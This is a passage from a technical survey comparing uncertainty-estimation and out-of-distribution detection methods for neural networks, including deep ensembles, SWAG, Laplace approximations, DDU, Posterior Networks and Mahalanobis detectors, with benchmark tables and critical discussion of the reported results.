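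*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different random starts with networks sampled around a single trained one, using CIFAR-10. The networks from different starts had nearly orthogonal weight vectors, and their predictions differed widely. The others were sampled using dropout masks, random directions and two kinds of Gaussian. Their predictions stayed close to those of the original network, even when their weights were far from the original's.

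A higher dropout rate makes the samples disagree more but also makes them less accurate. The study therefore measured diversity as the share of images on which a sample and the original network disagreed, divided by the sample's error rate, and compared this score with accuracy. Separately trained networks combined diversity and accuracy better than dropout samples did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their lead was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) attributes the advantage to the shape of the training loss. Separate runs reliably end in different basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them, whereas dropout samples all lie around one solution.

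These measurements describe diversity on familiar kinds of image. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five softmax networks on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. A single network's entropy in the gap could be low or high depending on the run, but the mutual information of the five networks was high in the gap and low elsewhere.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training and storage as one network. At test time it can take less computation than dropout, since it needs five passes and dropout often uses 20 or more. In Ray's comparison, the ensemble had a clear advantage over dropout only on near-OOD images.

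Separate runs can still agree where there is no data, as in the ring-shaped problem of Grefsrud and colleagues. *Prior and Posterior Networks* gives another example with petal measurements from three species of iris. One test point lay in a region with no data, about equally far from all three species. Both a 50-network ensemble and 50 dropout passes assigned higher probability to two of the species than to the third, while a network with a Dirichlet output gave an almost flat distribution. This is only one point in two dimensions, but it shows that a large ensemble does not always spread its predictions evenly over the classes.

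SWAG tries to get varied samples from one training run. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced it, fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits under a modified learning-rate schedule. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ are the saved weights, the samples come from

$$\mathcal{N}\Big(\bar\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} + \Sigma_{\mathrm{low\text{-}rank}}\big)\Big), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i .$$

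*DiffHybrid-UQ* (2024) explains that $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}$ holds the variance of each weight along the path. The low-rank part records how weights vary together without storing the whole path. Independent dropout masks cannot record this joint variation.

SWAG needs less computation than an ensemble but more than dropout. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) fine-tunes a trained network for some additional epochs, draws 30 sets of weights, and recomputes the batch normalisation statistics for each set on a tenth of the training data. Dropout needs none of these steps. In the comparison by Mitros and colleagues, SWAG's average gain over a plain network was more than twice dropout's. Its weakness is that all its samples lie around the end point of a single training run. Fort and colleagues tested two Gaussian sampling methods of this kind, and neither produced networks as diverse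 as those from separate training runs.

Some methods combine dropout with ensembling. *VOLTA* describes an active learning method by Pop and Fulop (2018) that trains several dropout networks from different initializations, because a single dropout network had suffered from mode collapse. Masksembles uses a small number of fixed masks that overlap less than dropout's random masks. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, it stays in a single basin of the loss, as dropout does, if the masks are too similar.

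### A limit on confidence far from the data

A Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and puts a Gaussian distribution over its weights, centred on their trained values. The covariance is the inverse of the training objective's curvature, so weights that the data determine closely get little variance. The last-layer version does this only for the final layer's weights and treats the earlier layers as a fixed function $\phi(x)$ that computes features.

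For two classes, the effect far from the data follows from a short calculation. Let the last-layer weights $w$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit $w \cdot \phi(x)$ then has mean $\mu\cdot\phi(x)$ and variance $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$. Far enough along a ray $rx$, a ReLU network's features grow as $ru$ plus a constant, for some vector $u$. The mean of the logit and its standard deviation therefore both grow in proportion to $r$, and their ratio settles at a fixed value. Each sampled weight vector gives a probability that tends to 0 or 1, so the average tends to the share of samples that favour the class:

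$$\lim_{r\to\infty} p = F\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot u}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, the limit is 0.977. If they are equal, it is 0.841.

Kristiadi and colleagues reach a similar result through the approximation

$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}\right),$$

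from which they derive an upper bound of $\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}\big)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Their proof covers only two classes, although they also report experiments with more.

MC dropout has the same kind of limit, which is the share of masks under which the network predicts a given class. This share can reach 1, because every mask can give the same prediction. A Gaussian with positive variance in every direction always gives both classes some share, so its limit stays below 1, but it can still be very close. The limit is 0.9999997 if the mean is five times the standard deviation.

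The theorem also doesn't prove that confidence falls with distance. By the same algebra, the upper bound holds at every input, including the training points. In a network without bias terms, multiplying the input by $r$ multiplies the features by $r$, so confidence rises along every ray from the origin until it levels off. In Kristiadi and colleagues' two-dimensional example, confidence was high near the data and lower elsewhere, but that pattern depends on the trained network and its covariance.

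The main setting is the variance of the prior over the weights. Raising it lowers confidence on inputs far from the training data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, where the network may become underconfident. Under the approximation above, a two-class network's predictions never change class, so its accuracy stays the same. Kristiadi and colleagues contrast this with MC dropout, which can move the decision boundary.

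The method needs no retraining, but its covariance matrix can be very large. A last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights, so the full matrix has about 4 trillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations that ignore many of the correlations between weights.

In a last-layer approximation, the uncertainty depends on the input only through the features $\phi(x)$. If the earlier layers give a bird and a cat the same features, the logit has the same mean and variance for both.

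### Features that preserve distance

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps OOD inputs to the same features as familiar inputs, so later layers cannot distinguish them. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because the loss rewards only features that separate the training classes, and the network can discard other differences between images.

One countermeasure is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. The formal requirement is a bi-Lipschitz constraint,

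$$K_L\, d(x, x') \;\le\; d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x, x'),$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower bound prevents collapse. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would harm generalisation.

Spectral normalisation can limit how much a residual network shrinks or stretches the distances between inputs. Each residual block outputs $x + g(x)$, its input plus a learned change. The normalisation limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, so that $g$ multiplies distances by at most some factor $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$, by the triangle inequality. With $c = 0.5$, the factor for eight blocks together lies between about 0.004 and 26.

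Even this loose guarantee doesn't cover a complete image network. A small colour photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which a ResNet-18 reduces to 512 final features. Within any region where the network is affine, at least 2,560 independent directions in image space leave the features unchanged, so no positive $K_L$ can hold for every pair of images. Spectral normalisation can therefore make collapse less common without ruling it out.

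Three methods build on this idea:

- DUQ (2020) learns a centre for each class and measures uncertainty by an RBF kernel of the distance to the nearest one. It penalises the gradients of the network to keep the features sensitive to the input.
- SNGP (2020) uses spectral normalisation and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.
- Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps an ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features and treats low density as a sign of unfamiliarity.

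Mukhoti and colleagues, who proposed DDU, compared all three on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 runs. The plain network and the ensemble use predictive entropy.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
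| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DUQ did worse than the plain network on all three sets, and SNGP did slightly worse than it on SVHN. DDU roughly matched the ensemble using one network and one forward pass. It gained 3.4 points over the plain network on SVHN but only 1.9 on CIFAR-100, which is closer to the training data.

The comparison doesn't include MC dropout. Mitros and colleagues (2020) reported gains from dropout, but on a weaker WideResNet with more room for improvement, so those gains don't show which method would perform better on the same network.

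DUQ and SNGP also have trouble separating uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to unfamiliarity. An ambiguous image lies between two of DUQ's class centres, and because the kernel decays exponentially with distance, DUQ can place it as far from both as it would an OOD image. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that SNGP does not model covariance between classes, which it would need to do to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. DDU measures ambiguity with softmax entropy and unfamiliarity with feature density.

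Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether DDU separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, using MNIST with added ambiguous digits for training and FashionMNIST as the OOD set. The densities of the two datasets overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, as one would expect from feature collapse, but not in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. The ResNet also has a different architecture, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on larger shares of the digits, density rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same. DDU's measure of unfamiliarity therefore fell as training data increased, which uncertainty from dropout with a fixed rate can fail to do.

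Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) requires little extra computation at test time, but the network needs residual connections and spectral normalisation during training. DDU's class probabilities come from a softmax, so they can be close to 1 even when the estimated density is low, which indicates an unfamiliar input.

### Density in place of OOD training data

A Posterior Network also estimates density in feature space, but uses it to set the parameters of a Dirichlet. The aim is to give unfamiliar inputs a flat Dirichlet without training on OOD examples. An encoder network maps an input to a short feature vector $z$. For each class $c$, a normalizing flow (an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution) estimates the density $p(z \mid c)$. With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$, the concentration parameters are

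$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c).$$

The second term is a pseudo-count, meant to represent the number of observed examples of class $c$ near $z$. Each density has to integrate to one, so high density near the training data forces low density elsewhere, a constraint that prior networks lack. Where the densities of all classes approach zero, the output approaches the flat Dirichlet and every class probability tends to $1/K$.

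*Posterior Network* compares the method with dropout and prior networks. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, in percent. They are based on Dirichlet precision for the Dirichlet models and on the variance of the predicted class's probability for dropout and the ensemble. The first column comes from readings of an electric motor, with two classes withheld as OOD data. The other two come from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, and the last uses images of house numbers with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

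| Method | Withheld motor classes | SVHN | SVHN, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 40.6 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
| Ensemble | 50.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 38.1 | 49.4 | 24.8 |
| Posterior Network | 88.7 | 77.7 | 99.3 |

The prior networks in this table used uniform noise as their OOD training data, which put them at a large disadvantage. In the MNIST experiment, the prior network trained with noise scored 53.8 on K-MNIST, a set of Japanese characters. Training with FashionMNIST instead raised the score to 78.1, closing more than half of the gap to the Posterior Network, which scored 94.6.

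Dropout's score also depends on the uncertainty measure. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, dropout scored 41.7 by variance but 72.9 by the largest average class probability, while the Posterior Network scored 72.8 by either kind of measure. With VGG-16, however, dropout scored only 51.4 by class probability, compared with 80.2 for the Posterior Network.

The flow adds only about 80 parameters per class, and a prediction takes one forward pass. But the encoder and the flow work best when they are trained together, so the method usually requires training a new network.

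The pseudo-counts are also less like counts than they appear in the formula, because a density depends on the scale of the features. For a class with 5,000 images whose features follow a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the density at the centre is about 0.0001 and the pseudo-count there is 0.5. If the encoder shrinks the standard deviation to 0.3, the pseudo-count rises to about 86,000, although the data have not changed.

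Training can set this scale to any value. The loss is the penalised log loss that Belief Matching uses, with a weight of $10^{-5}$ on the penalty. For a familiar input and ten classes, this loss is lowest at a precision of 100,010, regardless of the number of training images. Including $N_c$ in the formula therefore doesn't ensure that precision grows with the amount of training data.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes how the unlimited range of the pseudo-counts can lead to low confidence on familiar examples. If a familiar example of class 1 gets pseudo-counts of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, the Dirichlet is Dir(1.1, 1.01, 1.01), and class 1 has a probability of only 0.35. With ten classes, even a pseudo-count of 10 for the right class and 0 for the others gives the right class a probability of only 0.55.

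Poor features cause a more serious problem. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with two-dimensional features so that they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty to regions without training data, as intended, but the encoder had mapped the OOD images into the same region as the familiar ones. Adding feature dimensions does not always help. In the original paper, performance fell when there were too many. In the same paper's comparison of encoders, a ResNet classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than VGG-16 (87.9% against 84.9%) but had lower precision on SVHN (72.3 against 77.7).

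*Natural Posterior Network* (2021), a successor, gives a proof about inputs far from the data. The proof assumes that the encoder has no dead input features, meaning that changing any part of the input changes the encoder's output. *Natural Posterior Network* argues that features the encoder ignores are uninformative for the task, so it may be desirable that they don't affect the uncertainty. This defence is reasonable for background pixels but weaker for an unknown object, which may differ from the training classes in exactly the features that the encoder ignores.

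### Separate detectors

One can also leave the classifier alone and add a score that measures only unfamiliarity. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class,

$$\min_c \sqrt{(\phi(x)-m_c)^\top C^{-1} (\phi(x)-m_c)},$$

where $m_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $C$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where familiar images vary little.

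*Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) explains that the original version, by Lee and colleagues, combines distances from several layers with weights learned from known OOD examples. Like a prior network, it therefore needs OOD examples. Sjögren and Trygg's own detector needs neither OOD examples nor class labels. It fits a flat surface to the training features and measures how far a new input lies from it. They set the threshold using distances on held-out familiar data, which fixes the false-alarm rate but not the share of OOD inputs that the detector finds.

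Ray's May 2026 comparison shows how much a Mahalanobis detector depends on its features. An ordinary Mahalanobis detector had the lowest average AUROC of all the methods, far below dropout, while Ray's own detector, which also uses Mahalanobis distance, had the highest. Ray's detector takes features from an early and a late layer of the network and scales them to unit length. A small additional network, trained on familiar images, Gaussian noise and, in most versions, street numbers, then combines the distance with two other measures. The table gives AUROC in percent.

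| Method | CIFAR-100 subset | SVHN | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 83.9 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| Ordinary Mahalanobis | 57.5 | 60.7 | 85.6 | 67.9 |
| Ray's detector, default | 89.6 | 91.6 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Ray's detector, without CenterLoss | 90.8 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 94.8 |
| Ray's detector, trained on noise only | 89.1 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 93.8 |

CenterLoss is a training term that pulls the features of each class together. Ray concludes that it harms detection, but bases this on a gain of 1.2 points from a single run. Over five runs of the default version, the average had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

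According to the table of results, leaving street numbers out of the detector's training raised its score on SVHN from 91.6 to 92.2, and the average rose slightly too. Ray also states that performance fell and that the SVHN score dropped to 89.1, but the table gives 89.1 as the score on the CIFAR-100 subset. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the detector needs real OOD photographs, although all versions trained on noise like that in the third test set.

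Mahalanobis distance itself probably didn't cause the ordinary detector's poor score. That detector used Ray's weak plain network, while Ray's default detector used one with 93.4% accuracy. DDU also fits Gaussians to each class's features, and it scored 97.9 on SVHN using a spectrally normalised network with 96% accuracy.

A detector flags an input but doesn't correct the predicted probabilities. If a classifier gives a bird a 98% chance of being a cat, flagging the image leaves that probability unchanged. The system needs a separate rule for flagged inputs, such as passing them to a person. Ensembles, Laplace approximations and Posterior Networks change the class probabilities themselves, which can improve calibration on shifted images of known classes.

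The probability that a flagged input is OOD also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of familiar ones. Only 15% of the flagged inputs are then OOD. If half of all inputs were OOD, 95% of the inputs flagged by the same detector would be OOD.

### Near-OOD images and large pretrained models

Most remedies bring only small gains on near-OOD images. In the study by Mukhoti and colleagues, an ensemble of five beat the plain network by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, and DDU beat it by 1.9. The ensemble gained more, 5.1 points, on Ray's subset, where the plain network was weak. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on TinyImageNet, DDU scored 83.1 and the ensemble 83.0, compared with 81.5 for the plain network and 78.9 for SNGP. Both DDU and the ensemble seem to help on near-OOD images, but neither comes close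 to separating them perfectly from in-distribution images.

Ray's detector has the best near-OOD result in a comparison that includes dropout. Without training on the CIFAR-100 subset, its default version averaged 89.3 on those images over five runs, 1.5 points above the ensemble. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this result, and it covers only one small training set.

Datasets with finer distinctions between classes can be harder for dropout. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* tests dropout on CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). The table gives OOD detection scores, where higher is better.

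| Training set | Method | Accuracy | ImageNet-O | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Plain network | 47.2 | 85.2 | 65.2 | 36.7 |
| CUB-200 | MC dropout | 40.4 | 81.4 | 60.0 | 31.3 |
| Stanford Dogs | Plain network | 56.4 | 94.3 | 82.3 | 66.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | MC dropout | 49.8 | 90.1 | 73.3 | 51.5 |

Dropout was worse than the plain network in every column. Its lower accuracy suggests that dropout harmed training, so a lower dropout rate might have narrowed the gap. The paper reports that the single network it proposes outperformed an ensemble of ten on Places365 and in accuracy. This suggests that ensembles do not always perform best, although the result comes from the researchers who proposed the competing method.

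Several remedies are impractical for large pretrained models because they require more training or access to the original training run. SWAG needs the path that the weights took during training, as *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) points out, and someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have it. SWAG can start from a converged network and collect a new path during fine-tuning, but this adds training. *MUBen* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty methods on molecular models, lists dropout as needing no additional training, only a multiple of the usual prediction time. DDU and SNGP are hard to add to a trained model because they constrain the features during training.

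Comparisons on large models also tend to test weakened versions of the remedies. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses ensembles of only three models that differ in the order of their training data. On CIFAR-10 it applies a last-layer Laplace approximation that keeps many of the correlations between weights, but on ImageNet it ignores all of them because of limited resources. For language models, it uses dropout and Laplace only in LoRA layers, which are small sets of weights added for fine-tuning. A poor score in such a test may be due to the weakened version rather than the method itself.

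Fine-tuning may also remove much of an ensemble's advantage. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that, once a network is past a point early in training, copies trained further with different data orders stay connected by a straight path of low loss. A pretrained model is probably well past this point when fine-tuning starts. If its fine-tuned copies end in the same region of low loss, or basin, their predictions may vary only slightly more than dropout samples do. Training each member from scratch would avoid this, but few groups could afford it for a large model.

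Methods that work on a trained network's features or activations are easier to apply. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) compares its own method with dropout, ensembles, last-layer Laplace approximations and SNGP on pretrained residual networks of 20 to 56 layers. It says that many strong OOD detectors need too much computation at test time, while fast ones often detect OOD inputs less well. Its own method gave better predictive likelihoods than most of the others on heavily rotated images. The networks are small by current standards. The OOD set was SVHN, so the results don't show how the method would perform on near-OOD data.

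Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that large models pretrained on very large datasets with contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell images apart without class labels, could learn features that resist collapse. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance would then work better without any change to the network. The researchers did not test this. Density estimates would still fail for an unfamiliar object whose features matched those of a familiar one.
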